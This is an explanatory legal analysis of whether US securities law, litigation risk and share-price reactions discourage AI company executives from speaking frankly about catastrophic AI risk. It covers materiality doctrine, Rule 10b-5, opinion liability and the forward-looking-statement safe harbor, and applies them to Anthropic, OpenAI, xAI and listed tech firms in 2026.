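# Securities law and market reactions as reasons for AI executives to stay quiet about catastrophic risk

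## The argument and the companies it could apply to

Some of the people who build advanced AI systems think the technology carries a catastrophic risk, meaning a chance that it causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A few estimate that chance, which researchers call p(doom). Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 an employee of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Chief executives tend to give such figures less often, and the head of a large publicly traded company is more likely to call AI a great benefit that needs careful handling. One explanation is that speaking candidly is too risky for these executives, either because of American securities law (the rules on selling and trading shares and other investments) or because of how the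 stock market would react.

The explanation is strongest when it assumes no bad faith. Take a chief executive who sincerely puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten. If she gives that number in public, some investors may sell her company's shares. If the price drops far enough, shareholders' lawyers will search the company's earlier statements for one that her remark contradicts. Cooley's *2025's defining AI securities litigation* (2026) describes how plaintiffs' lawyers already watch for gaps between what companies disclosed about AI and how they performed. They watch most closely when share prices fall. Her own lawyers will ask what the company gains by taking that legal risk, and she will struggle to name anything. Declining to give a figure carries no comparable risk. So she says less than she believes, out of ordinary prudence, and chief executives at other companies do the same.

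The website The State of AI applied this reasoning to Anthropic in September 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The site's writer argued that Anthropic's warnings had been a kind of advertising, because they distinguished it as the laboratory that took the danger seriously, but that in a share offering the same warnings become legal representations to buyers. The writer concluded that Anthropic's candor, which had carried no penalty, was about to carry one.

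Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has said something similar about his own company. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed draft papers for a share offering but might wait, since some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September Altman called it an "ill-advised moment to go public" given "everything happening with safety" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). At a conference in November he again said that the industry faced crucial safety decisions and that a listing had real drawbacks at such a time (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*). These remarks support the argument only in part, because Altman was talking about decisions and did not mention speech. OpenAI also has other reasons to stay private for now. Its latest quarterly operating loss was about $13.5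 billion, against $567 million at Anthropic, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026).

### Three claims that need different evidence

The argument combines three claims: that the law forbids frank talk about catastrophic risk, that such talk invites lawsuits, and that it moves share prices and so harms shareholders. Any one of these could be true even if the other two are false.

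Securities law does not forbid frank warnings about catastrophic risk. Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its 2026 offering papers, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reported, and then sold the shares. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose the risks to investors, as Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* points out, so the rules on offerings encourage such warnings. The law may still restrict when an executive can speak, to whom, and how far her words can depart from the company's filings.

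A company can be sued over a lawful remark, so the claim about lawsuits needs its own evidence, including what shareholders have sued over and how judges have decided the cases. Cooley, a law firm, counted seven AI-related securities suits in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 14 in the first three quarters of 2025. (Semafor names Cooley among the firms working on OpenAI's offering, so it has clients with a stake in the subject.) In the cycle Cooley describes, markets reward news of AI progress, companies promote their AI capabilities, performance falls short, and shareholders sue. The rising count therefore shows that boasting about AI is risky, but it is weak evidence that warning about AI is.

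Testing the claim about prices requires measuring how far a share moved after a warning, minus the part explained by the movement of the whole market. If a warning does lower the price, current shareholders lose, but people who would have bought the next day at the higher price are better off, and securities law exists to protect buyers as much as holders. The claim that a warning "harms shareholders" is therefore about current shareholders only, and how much that harm constrains an executive depends on what those shareholders can do to her.

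Outside shareholders can do little at some AI companies. Elon Musk holds roughly 85% of the votes at SpaceX, which owns the AI laboratory xAI, according to KNBA's *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders together hold 50.1% of the vote, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, so outside shareholders cannot outvote the founders or the trust, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it is legally required to balance shareholders' interests against "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*.

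Investors can put pressure on executives through funding as well as votes. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, and holds about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments. It will probably have to raise money again, and a lower share price would make that more expensive. Private companies face the same pressure. OpenAI set out in September to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, and by December, Exame reports, it was seeking up to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. If frank talk about catastrophic risk frightens investors, Altman would have a harder time raising the next round.

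Speaking frankly can also cost shareholders money for reasons unrelated to securities law. Anthropic told investors that its executives' public statements had drawn criticism from influential politicians and regulators, and that its positions could lead to investigations or unfavourable treatment in government purchasing, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report relaying Politico. An executive who kept quiet for that reason would be avoiding conflict with the government, even if she cited her duty to shareholders.

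### Opinions, product claims and company facts

"Talking about risk" covers three different kinds of statement, each with a different legal position, though people who make the argument often treat them as a single activity.

"I put the chance of catastrophe at 10%" is a general opinion about the whole technology and everyone who builds it, and nobody can check it against a company's records. Paul Christiano, who formerly led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend), offered an opinion of this kind in the week he joined OpenAI's board. He wrote that he expects "we will permanently lose control" of superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, if people build it without better alignment methods, as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The precision of a percentage can mislead, because an investor and a researcher could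 interpret the same figure differently. Axios notes that inside a laboratory a 10% p(doom) may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas almost nobody outside would accept a one-in-ten risk from a plane or a drug.

"Our safeguards stop the model from helping anyone build a biological weapon" is a claim about the company's own products, so test results and incident logs can support or contradict it. Written contradictions are becoming more likely because several American states now require AI companies to publish safety frameworks and send regulators reports on catastrophic risk. If those reports differ from what the company tells investors, it faces what Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) calls dual exposure, under the state AI laws and also under securities, fraud or consumer protection law.

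Another category is the undisclosed company fact, such as a failed safety test, a break-in, or a decision to postpone a product. For example, Anthropic disclosed in papers filed on 26 October 2026, among the risks to investors, that it had recently put off training a new model by more than a month to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that described the delay as at least six weeks, from November to January. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post in the personal newsletter *Tech Trenches*, compared the two disclosures and complained that no outsider could verify either date. The complaint would not apply to a p(doom), which has no underlying record to verify.

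A company has good legal reasons to control when and how it releases facts like the delay. The argument gets much of its plausibility from those reasons, but they do not apply to opinions. An executive can tell an interviewer that AI might end civilisation without revealing any test result. The fact that talk of extinction alarms investors also does not excuse an executive who conceals a failed test.

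Opinion is harder to separate from product claims at a company that sells only frontier AI. In September 2026, Mint reports, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) that could take over the entire internet. He was speaking of AI in general, but Anthropic builds some of the most capable systems, so an investor might reasonably have taken his warning as a forecast about Claude. The same statement from the head of a chip maker would be much closer to pure opinion.

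### The regulator, the two Acts and the documents

Most of the relevant law comes from two statutes passed during the Great Depression. The first, the Securities Act of 1933, governs the sale of new shares and other securities. A company that wants to sell to the public must first register the offering, usually on Form S-1, and must give buyers the part of the form called the prospectus, which describes the company's business, accounts and risks. The Act exempts many private sales to wealthy or professional investors, so OpenAI could raise $122 billion in 2026 without publishing a prospectus.

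The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 governs trading after that point. It created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that writes the detailed rules, reviews companies' filings and brings civil cases against those who break the rules. The SEC is concerned with whether investors received accurate information, not whether a share is a good investment. The Act requires listed companies to file an annual report, the 10-K, and a shorter report, the 10-Q, after each of the first three quarters of their financial year.

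Prospectuses and 10-Ks contain risk factors, passages that describe what could make the investment lose value. They inform investors and protect the company against later complaints that nobody warned them. Meredith Ervine, who writes on a blog for securities lawyers, asked in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's "Judgment Day"?* (2026) whether companies should include human extinction. She recognized the humor in the question, since nobody would be left to sue. But AI chief executives had speculated about extinction in public, and she thought it would look strange for a company to promise that AI could transform the world for the better without mentioning that it could also end the world.

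Anthropic and OpenAI both submitted draft IPO registrations to the SEC confidentially in June 2026. A confidential filing lets a company prepare an offering without yet publishing its accounts or risk disclosures (The Paypers, *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*).

### What a plaintiff must prove under Rule 10b-5

Most of the legal worry about stray remarks concerns Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942 under the 1934 Act. The rule prohibits deception in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in private companies, so it has always applied to OpenAI and its executives.

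An investor who sues under the rule has to prove several things:

- The defendant made a false statement, or left out a fact and so made a statement misleading.
- The falsehood or omission was material: important enough that a reasonable investor would probably weigh it.
- The defendant intended to deceive or, as the federal appeals courts read the rule, was reckless about the truth to an extreme degree. Lawyers call this state of mind scienter.
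- The investor relied on the statement when buying or selling.
- The falsehood caused the investor's loss.

In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court made it easier to show reliance for thousands of shareholders at once. Where shares trade in an efficient market, courts may presume that the price reflected the company's public statements and that anyone who traded at that price relied on them. Shareholders of a private company can rarely use this presumption, which makes a class action against one much harder. On loss, the Court held in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005) that investors must connect the falsehood to a later loss, typically by showing that the price dropped when the truth came out. Having paid an inflated price is not enough. Lawyers call the news that reveals the truth a corrective disclosure. The SEC can bring its own cases under the rule without proving reliance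 or loss.

If the imaginary chief executive says "10%" on a Monday and the shares fall 8%, someone who bought the previous week has lost money because of her remark. But if she believes the figure and conceals no facts that undercut it, she has said nothing false. To have a viable case, the investor must find an earlier false statement, such as a claim that the company's tests had found no serious danger when they had. The earlier reassurance is then the unlawful act, and her frank remark is the corrective disclosure. Someone who sold in alarm on Monday before the shares recovered would need to prove that she did not believe her own number.

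Rule 10b-5 poses the greatest risk to people who have given reassurances that they did not believe or had no basis for, because candour would expose those earlier statements. An executive who has been frank from the start has far less to fear from the rule, although she may still have to pay lawyers to get a weak case dismissed.

### Which rules apply to which company

The companies that build frontier AI differ in legal status, and for some of them it changed during 2026. Avcioglu's *SpaceX closes 1st trading day up 19%, market cap tops $2.1T* (2026) includes Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Amazon among the world's largest listed companies, and all five have been listed throughout the AI boom. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de SpaceX*, and listed four months later. Anthropic listed in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece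 of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). OpenAI remains private. The table shows each company's status in early December 2026. Regulation FD, in the last column, is the SEC rule that bars listed companies from giving material nonpublic information only to selected investors or analysts. The quiet period is the time around a share offering when the law restricts what a company may say publicly.

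| Company | Status | Public filings | Main rules on what it says |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Amazon | Listed throughout (Microsoft since 1986, Amazon 1997, Nvidia 1999, Alphabet as Google 2004, Meta as Facebook 2012) | 10-K and 10-Q | Rule 10b-5; Regulation FD |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Private until 12 June 2026, listed since | Prospectus in June 2026; regular reports since | Rule 10b-5 throughout; quiet period around the offering; Regulation FD since listing |
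| Anthropic | Private until 19 November 2026, listed since | S-1 public from 26 October 2026; regular reports from now on | Rule 10b-5 throughout; quiet period around the offering; Regulation FD since listing |
| OpenAI | Private; confidential draft filed June 2026; now aims to list in the first half of 2027 | None yet | Rule 10b-5; limits on publicity ahead of a planned offering |

An executive who voices an opinion may run both a private company and a listed one. Musk ran xAI as a private company while he was also chief executive of Tesla, which was listed. An executive's warning can also affect companies he or she does not run. Amazon and Google each hold a stake in Anthropic worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, The Tech Portal reports, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia all bought shares in the private placement that accompanied the offering. If Amodei alarms investors, shareholders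 in those companies could lose money too, though he owes them no duty and does not write the companies' filings.

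## When a belief about catastrophe is material, and when silence is lawful

A chief executive who privately fears an AI catastrophe and says nothing about it breaks the law only if her belief is material and some rule requires her to disclose it. The Supreme Court has repeatedly rejected the idea that a company must reveal anything its investors would care about. But it has defined materiality broadly enough that a belief about catastrophe might qualify.

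### What makes information material

The definition comes from a dispute over a merger. In 1969 National Industries, which owned 34% of a company called TSC, arranged to absorb it, and the two companies sent shareholders a joint statement asking for their votes. A shareholder, Northway, sued because the statement left out several facts, including that one National executive chaired TSC's board and another chaired its executive committee. A federal appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

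The Supreme Court found that bar too low in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). It held that a court must find it substantially likely, not merely possible, that a reasonable shareholder would have considered the missing fact important when deciding how to vote. Put another way, the fact must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. It need not be enough to change the shareholder's vote. The justices worried that under a looser test, managers afraid of lawsuits would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

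*Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the case that made class actions easier, also extended this definition to Rule 10b-5 and to events that may never happen. The company, Basic, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks while it was holding them, and shareholders who sold after the denials missed the takeover price. The Court rejected Basic's argument that talks become material only once the two sides agree on price and structure. It told judges to weigh both the probability of the event and its magnitude for the company. When the case went back to the appeals court, that court described this in *Levinson v. Basic Incorporated* as an inquiry that depends on the facts of each case.

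An unlikely event can be material if its effect would be large enough. The justices quoted an earlier judge's remark that a buyout is the most important event in a small corporation's life, "to wit, its death", so talks about one can become material earlier than talks about lesser deals. A catastrophe that destroyed the company would be at least as important.

Doctors told Matrixx Initiatives that more than ten patients had lost their sense of smell after using its cold remedy, Zicam, but the company went on forecasting strong growth. Matrixx argued that reports too few to be statistically significant could not be material. The Supreme Court rejected this argument 9–0, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011). Judges must instead consider the "source, content, and context" of the information, according to vLex's *High Court Again Rejects Bright Line Rule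 For Pleading Materiality*, and statistical significance is only one relevant factor. Not every complaint is material under this ruling, but companies cannot dismiss evidence merely because it falls short of scientific proof.

### A 10% belief at a $1.5 trillion company

Suppose a listed company is worth $1.5 trillion, and its chief executive privately believes there is a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe that would make its shares worthless. The simplest calculation under the approach in *Basic* multiplies the two numbers, for an expected loss of $150 billion.

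In Staff Accounting Bulletin 99 (1999), the SEC's staff discussed when an error in financial statements is large enough to be material. Accountants had been using a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% of an item in the accounts, such as net income, was probably immaterial. The staff accepted 5% as a first step but warned against relying on it alone, because a small error can matter if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. Five percent of the $1.5 trillion market value is $75 billion, so the expected loss is twice the threshold. The comparison is loose, since the bulletin concerns errors in financial statements and market value is not an item in them. The loss would look even larger measured against a year's profit.

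The date of the catastrophe also matters. If payouts to shareholders grow by 5% a year and investors discount them at 8%, about 57% of today's share value comes from payouts more than twenty years away. A 10% chance of catastrophe in year twenty would cost shareholders about $85 billion in today's money. That loss is still above the threshold, but a later date or a slightly lower probability would bring it below.

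Her 10% could be material even if it is a guess, because under *Matrixx* information can be material without being statistically sound. In *TSC*, the Court said that doubt about whether National controlled TSC would not have excused leaving out facts that strongly suggested control, such as its 34% stake. But Matrixx had reports from doctors about particular patients, and TSC's shareholders could have drawn their own conclusions from the size of the stake. If the chief executive's figure rests on no internal evidence, disclosing it would give investors nothing similar to examine. A reasonable investor would give it some weight because of who she is, but probably not much.

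Investors may already have taken the danger into account, since laboratory employees and, as Ervine noted, chief executives have discussed it in public. Under the "total mix" test, an executive's belief counts toward materiality only for what it adds to that public information. In *TSC*, the joint proxy statement had already disclosed National's stake and its five seats on a ten-member board, so the justices declined to hold the omitted job titles material without a trial.

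A formula can combine both objections. Let V be the company's value, p the executive's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, q investors' current estimate, and w the fraction of the gap between the two that investors would close on hearing hers. The change in expected value is V × w × (p − q). The table shows the result for V = $1.5 trillion and p = 10%.

| Probability investors already assume | They adopt her figure | They move halfway | They move a tenth of the way |
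|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $150 billion | $75 billion | $15 billion |
| 3% | $105 billion | $52.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
| 8% | $30 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion |

The loss reaches $75 billion only if investors had thought little about catastrophe and then largely took her word for it. The inputs are invented, and a court would not apply the formula mechanically, but the calculation shows that $150 billion is an upper limit that depends on generous assumptions. Evidence on share prices is needed to judge whether investors react this way.

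A shareholder would sue over the fall in the share price when the executive's belief came out. Courts would still exist then, so the objection that nobody could collect damages after extinction fails as a legal argument.

The objection is stronger when applied to what investors would consider important. If everyone dies, a government bond is as worthless as a share in an AI company, so the chance of extinction gives an investor little reason to prefer one to the other, though it might persuade her to save less and spend more. The catastrophes that matter to her choice of investments are those that she survives and the company does not, for example because governments seize or close it after a disaster. If the executive's 10% consists of 6 points for extinction and 4 for disasters of that kind, the relevant expected loss is $60 billion, which is below the 5% mark.

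Her belief could also be material because it may predict what she will do. A chief executive who puts the risk at 10% might delay a profitable product or spend more on security. Investors would want to know about such a decision even if they thought her estimate absurd. In that case the important information is the company's plan, which a lawyer would treat like any other plan.

### Silence, half-truths and the exceptions

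Even if a court found an AI executive's belief about catastrophe material, she could normally keep it to herself. In a footnote to *Basic*, the Court wrote that silence is not misleading under Rule 10b-5 without a duty to disclose, and that "no comment" generally counts as silence. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described the ruling as an apparent middle ground between requiring full disclosure of merger talks and letting officers deny them until the announcement. The Court repeated the point about silence in *Matrixx*, writing that companies can limit what they must disclose "by controlling what they say to the market". The Washington Legal Foundation (2017), a free-enterprise legal group, quoted that passage in a brief arguing that shareholders should not be able to sue under Rule 10b-5 over an omission alone.

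The Court settled the issue in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024). A Macquarie subsidiary stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and an international shipping rule was about to cut demand for it. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its reports. When the company later announced a drop in storage contracts, its shares fell about 41%, and an investor, Moab, sued. Moab relied on Item 303, an SEC requirement that companies discuss known trends and uncertainties likely to affect their results.

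The justices held unanimously that the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements prohibits half-truths but not pure omissions, even if another rule required disclosure of the omitted information. Justice Sotomayor likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

An AI executive who never discusses catastrophic risk makes a pure omission. If she tells investors that her company "studies catastrophic risk closely and has found nothing that would delay our products", but leaves out a study that recommended a delay, she tells a half-truth. Many harder cases fall between these two, such as that of an executive who speaks at length about AI's benefits and never mentions the danger. *Macquarie* gives little help with them, because the Court declined to say when a statement is misleading as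 a half-truth.

Private investors cannot sue over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5(b), but the Supreme Court noted that the SEC can still enforce its own disclosure requirements, including Item 303. That item applies to uncertainties that are "reasonably likely" to have a material effect, a standard the SEC places between "remote" and "more likely than not". It is unclear whether an executive's belief in a 10% chance of catastrophe, with no date attached, meets that standard.

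The documents for a public share offering are subject to a stricter rule. Section 11 of the Securities Act lets buyers sue if the registration statement omits a material fact that the rules require it to contain, and they do not have to show an intent to deceive. An executive who knows of a failed safety test that would alarm investors also cannot lawfully sell her own shares until she has made sure the result is public.

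### When an opinion can mislead

Most statements about catastrophic risk are opinions, and the leading case on liability for opinions is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The buyers argued that Omnicare was liable simply because its belief had turned out to be wrong.

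The Court disagreed, holding that a sincere opinion does not become an untrue statement of fact just because events later prove it wrong, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council* (2015). A company can still be liable if it did not hold the opinion, or if it left out material facts about its inquiry or knowledge that conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. The Court decided *Omnicare* under Section 11, but federal appeals courts have since applied much of its reasoning to Rule 10b-5.

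Under this reasoning, an executive who sincerely puts the risk at 10% is legally safe even if the true risk is 1% or 50%. But if she privately believes 10% and tells investors "I think the risk is negligible", she has misstated her own opinion. This would be hard to prove, because a plaintiff would need emails, notes or witnesses to show what she really thought.

In a footnote in *Omnicare*, the justices said that a speaker who lies about her opinion is not liable under Section 11 if the opinion happens to be correct. Their example was a chief executive who claims, without believing it, that her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, when in fact they do. Nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe the way they can measure a television's resolution. If an executive insincerely called the risk negligible, a plaintiff would struggle to prove her wrong,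 and she might escape liability for a deliberate lie. This makes the law's prohibition on insincere opinions weaker for catastrophic risk than for almost any other subject.

A claim based on omitted facts is more promising for the plaintiff. Suppose the executive says, "Our researchers have looked hard at this and I believe the risk is tiny", when her researchers reported a serious danger. A court can compare their report with what she said. The investor's task is still demanding. The law firm White & Case quotes the Court as requiring the investor to identify "particular (and material) facts" about the basis of the opinion, and as observing that opinions sometimes rest on "a weighing of competing facts". One dissenting safety researcher would probably not be enough if the rest of the team agreed with the executive.

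The setting also affects what listeners may assume about an opinion's basis. The Supreme Court (2015) emphasized context, contrasting formal registration statements with the off-the-cuff judgments people express in daily life. An investor who hears a p(doom) on a podcast should not assume that a team of analysts produced it. The same figure in a prospectus would suggest more research.

### Vague optimism

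Courts also protect puffery, meaning praise too vague to prove true or false, and usually treat it as immaterial. Polek (2026), in *When AI Puffery Becomes Actionable Securities Fraud*, gives the example of Align Technology, the maker of Invisalign, whose executives called China a "great growth market" and their performance there "tremendous". A federal appeals court treated the remarks as ordinary corporate optimism in 2022.

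It can be difficult to tell which statements about AI are legally actionable. GitLab, a software company, told investors that it already had 14 AI features available. Investors could seemingly check that claim, but in August 2025 a federal judge dismissed a suit over this and similar remarks. The judge found that the remarks were either puffery or forward-looking, and that the plaintiffs had not adequately shown falsity or intent. Polek argues that courts may come to focus on whether a rational investor would use a statement to update a valuation model, and points to research suggesting that investors do respond to substantive AI disclosures.

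Under this doctrine, an executive who worries about catastrophe can safely make vague, optimistic statements. She can say that AI will be "an enormous benefit if we get it right" while privately believing there is a 10% chance that people will get it wrong. Her remark is too vague to be false, and "if we get it right" even hints at her concern. Vague warnings such as "this technology carries serious risks" are treated the same way, because they are no easier to disprove. But a specific reassurance such as "our models cannot help anyone build a weapon" is not protected, because it could be proved false.

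### Does the law discourage frankness?

These rules are lenient toward an executive's general opinion about catastrophe, whether she withholds it or states it sincerely. None of the five Supreme Court decisions supports the popular fear that a court would punish her for stating her real p(doom).

A claim about the company's own products is riskier. "We believe our safeguards are adequate" is phrased as an opinion, but under *Omnicare* a reasonable investor could assume that the company had tested them and that the results did not contradict the claim. A laboratory that advertises its safety work also can no longer rely on silence about that subject, because omissions can make the advertisement a half-truth.

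The *Basic* test works best on undisclosed company facts, because the probability and the loss can both be estimated from records. If a failed safety test creates a 30% chance that the $1.5 trillion company will have to abandon a product worth $300 billion, the expected loss is $90 billion, or 6% of its value. Unlike the p(doom), that estimate rests on a test report and a sales forecast. The company may still be able to stay silent for a time, but it cannot describe the product as though it had passed the test.

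The law mainly prohibits saying one thing while believing or knowing another. But it also gives companies a mild incentive to say less, because a company that never mentions a subject has little to correct, while one that discusses it must not leave out facts that would make its remarks misleading. Federal appeals courts also disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when made and has since become misleading. An executive who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% in 2024 and now believes it is 10% would therefore need to ask her lawyers whether she must update the figure, which she would not have to do if she had never given one.

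This incentive to stay quiet is real but weak. It applies to every subject a company talks about, including sales and competition, which executives discuss often. It is also stronger for reassurances than for warnings, because later bad news is more likely to contradict a reassurance.

### Widening materiality to draw out disclosure

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, want the law to require more disclosure from AI companies and endorse a lower bar for materiality. They propose that the SEC publish guidance on which AI risks and incidents are material, add a standing section on AI to the 10-K, and create an AI item on Form 8-K, which listed companies use to announce important events within four business days. Their model is a 2023 SEC rule that requires companies to report material cyberattacks this way.

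Of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings made between November 2022 and September 2025, a small language model labelled 4,952 positive, 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. The rest had too little text to classify. The filings rarely mentioned safety. By this count, companies volunteer good news about AI more readily than bad, though the count doesn't measure how much bad news they had to report.

A lower threshold could produce pages of boilerplate, which is the danger the justices described in *TSC*. Strauss and colleagues themselves complain that companies already disclose platitudes. They propose that companies report concrete incidents, such as systemic model failures, major outages and important changes to safety guardrails, when these have a meaningful effect on operations, customers, compliance or financial results.

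That list would reveal some of the most important undisclosed company facts, but not an executive's p(doom), because a belief about the future of the technology is not an incident. The proposal deliberately ties reporting to business effects and excludes "abstract capabilities", so a dangerous ability found in testing might also go unreported until it affected the business.

The proposal would also cover private companies, which are mostly exempt from the present reporting rules. The 2012 JOBS Act raised the number of shareholders a company can have before it must register with the SEC from 500 to 2,000, with a separate limit of 500 for investors who do not meet wealth or income tests. Strauss and colleagues would reverse those changes and suggest capping exempt private fundraising at, for example, $1 billion over a company's lifetime. Under those rules, OpenAI, which raised $122 billion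 in 2026 alone, would have had to start filing public reports long ago.

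## Legal protection for forecasts and risk warnings

In the early 1990s technology companies complained that shareholders sued them whenever a forecast turned out wrong, even if no one had lied. In 1995 Congress passed the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act over President Clinton's veto. The Act created a safe harbor, a set of conditions under which private investors cannot win damages over a statement about the future. It gives listed companies broad protection when they forecast their own business. It does not protect private laboratories or companies making their first public share offering, and it probably does not cover general predictions about what AI will do to the world.

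### What the safe harbor covers

The U.S. Code defines forward-looking statements by listing several kinds, including projections of revenue, earnings and other financial items; management's plans and objectives for future operations, expressly including plans for products; statements of future economic performance; and the assumptions behind any of these. "We expect revenue to double by 2028" is a projection, and "We plan to release the next model in March" is a plan. The list does not include predictions about humanity, though the SEC may add further kinds of projection by rule.

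The safe harbor covers only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC, their officers, directors and employees, and some outside advisers. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Alphabet, qualifies, but Altman does not. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the SEC can still bring a case over a forecast that meets every condition.

A listed company can qualify by identifying its forecast as forward-looking and adding "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could change the result. A court then need not consider whether the executive believed the forecast. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, Washington and other western states, read the statute this way in *In re Cutera* (2010). In theory, an executive could therefore escape liability for a forecast she did not believe.

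For a spoken forecast, the speaker can refer listeners to a written document that contains the warnings, including any SEC filing. She must also say that the statement is forward-looking and that results might differ materially. This is why calls with investors usually open with a disclaimer, though few people read one on a podcast.

A company that gave no warnings with a forecast can still win a lawsuit over it, because the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false or misleading. If the company itself made the statement, the investor must prove that an executive officer who made or approved it knew this. Actual knowledge is harder to prove than extreme recklessness, which can satisfy the usual test under Rule 10b-5. An executive who makes a careless forecast therefore faces less legal risk than one who makes an equally careless claim about the present.

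Judges have disagreed about how good the warnings must be. Baxter, a maker of medical products, forecast strong growth for 2002 and listed several risks, but its results disappointed and its shares fell. In *Asher v. Baxter* (2004), the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to dismiss the shareholders' suit. Without Baxter's internal records, the judges could not tell whether the company had named the risks it then considered most important. Some commentators feared that companies would stop issuing forecasts to avoid long and expensive fights over documents. In a 2007 article, the law firm Paul, Weiss concluded that the safe harbor had not collapsed as feared.

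That is a modest reason to doubt that legal risk alone keeps AI executives quiet. They have less to gain from publishing a p(doom) estimate than an earnings forecast.

### First share offerings and the older court doctrine

Congress excluded several kinds of statement from the safe harbor, including forecasts made in connection with an initial public offering or a tender offer (a public bid for a company's shares) and forecasts in financial statements. A company also loses protection for three years for forecasts about its business if a court or agency orders it to stop violating the antifraud rules, unless the SEC grants an exception. An AI company that accepted such an order over one exaggerated product claim could therefore lose protection for forecasts about its other products and activities too.

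Lawsuits over share offerings often arise under the 1933 Act, which has a matching provision, the U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements*. That provision also excludes initial public offerings. In a letter to the SEC, the law professor Amanda Rose argued that the exclusion prevents nearly all public disclosure of management projections around IPOs, which harms reasonable investors. Her argument is good evidence that legal exposure can keep companies quiet about a subject that buyers care about. But it concerns financial projections and does not carry over easily to risk warnings, which companies must include in a prospectus.

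Judges protected forecasts accompanied by warnings before Congress did. In 1988 Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino in Atlantic City sold $675 million of bonds, stating in the prospectus its belief that it would earn enough to cover the debt. It earned too little, and bondholders sued. In *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation* (1993), the federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the dismissal of the suit, because the casino had also warned at length in the prospectus that it might not earn enough. A reasonable buyer who read the whole document would not have relied on the optimistic sentence. Lawyers call this the "bespeaks caution" doctrine. The judges wanted warnings tailored to the particular forecast and thought a blanket statement about risk would usually not be enough.

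Private companies and companies making a first offering can use the bespeaks caution doctrine, but it does not fully replace the safe harbor. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) cautions that the available defenses are not always interchangeable. The doctrine depends entirely on warnings and has no equivalent of the safe harbor's actual-knowledge test, so an executive at a private laboratory who makes a forecast without warnings has only the ordinary rules to protect her.

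Since 1979, SEC Rules 175 and 3b-6 have also protected forecasts in documents filed with the agency, including a company's first registration statement, as long as the company had a reasonable basis for the forecast and made it in good faith. The rules define a forecast much as the 1995 Act does.

| Who makes the forecast, and where | 1995 safe harbor | Bespeaks caution | SEC Rules 175 and 3b-6 |
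|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, in the discussion of its business in a 10-K | Yes | Yes, with warnings | Yes |
| Alphabet's chief executive, in an interview | Yes | Yes, with warnings | Only if the forecast is also in a filing |
| Anthropic, in its 2026 prospectus | No | Yes, with warnings | Yes |
| Anthropic's chief executive, in an interview after the listing | Yes, unless connected with the offering | Yes, with warnings | Only if the forecast is also in a filing |
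| OpenAI's chief executive, in an interview in 2026 | No | Yes, with warnings | No |

None of these defenses covers a false statement about the present or the past. In 1996 a federal judge in New York gave the example of a hiker who tells his companion to walk slowly because there might be a ditch ahead, when the hiker is nearly certain that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

### Why companies warn about so much

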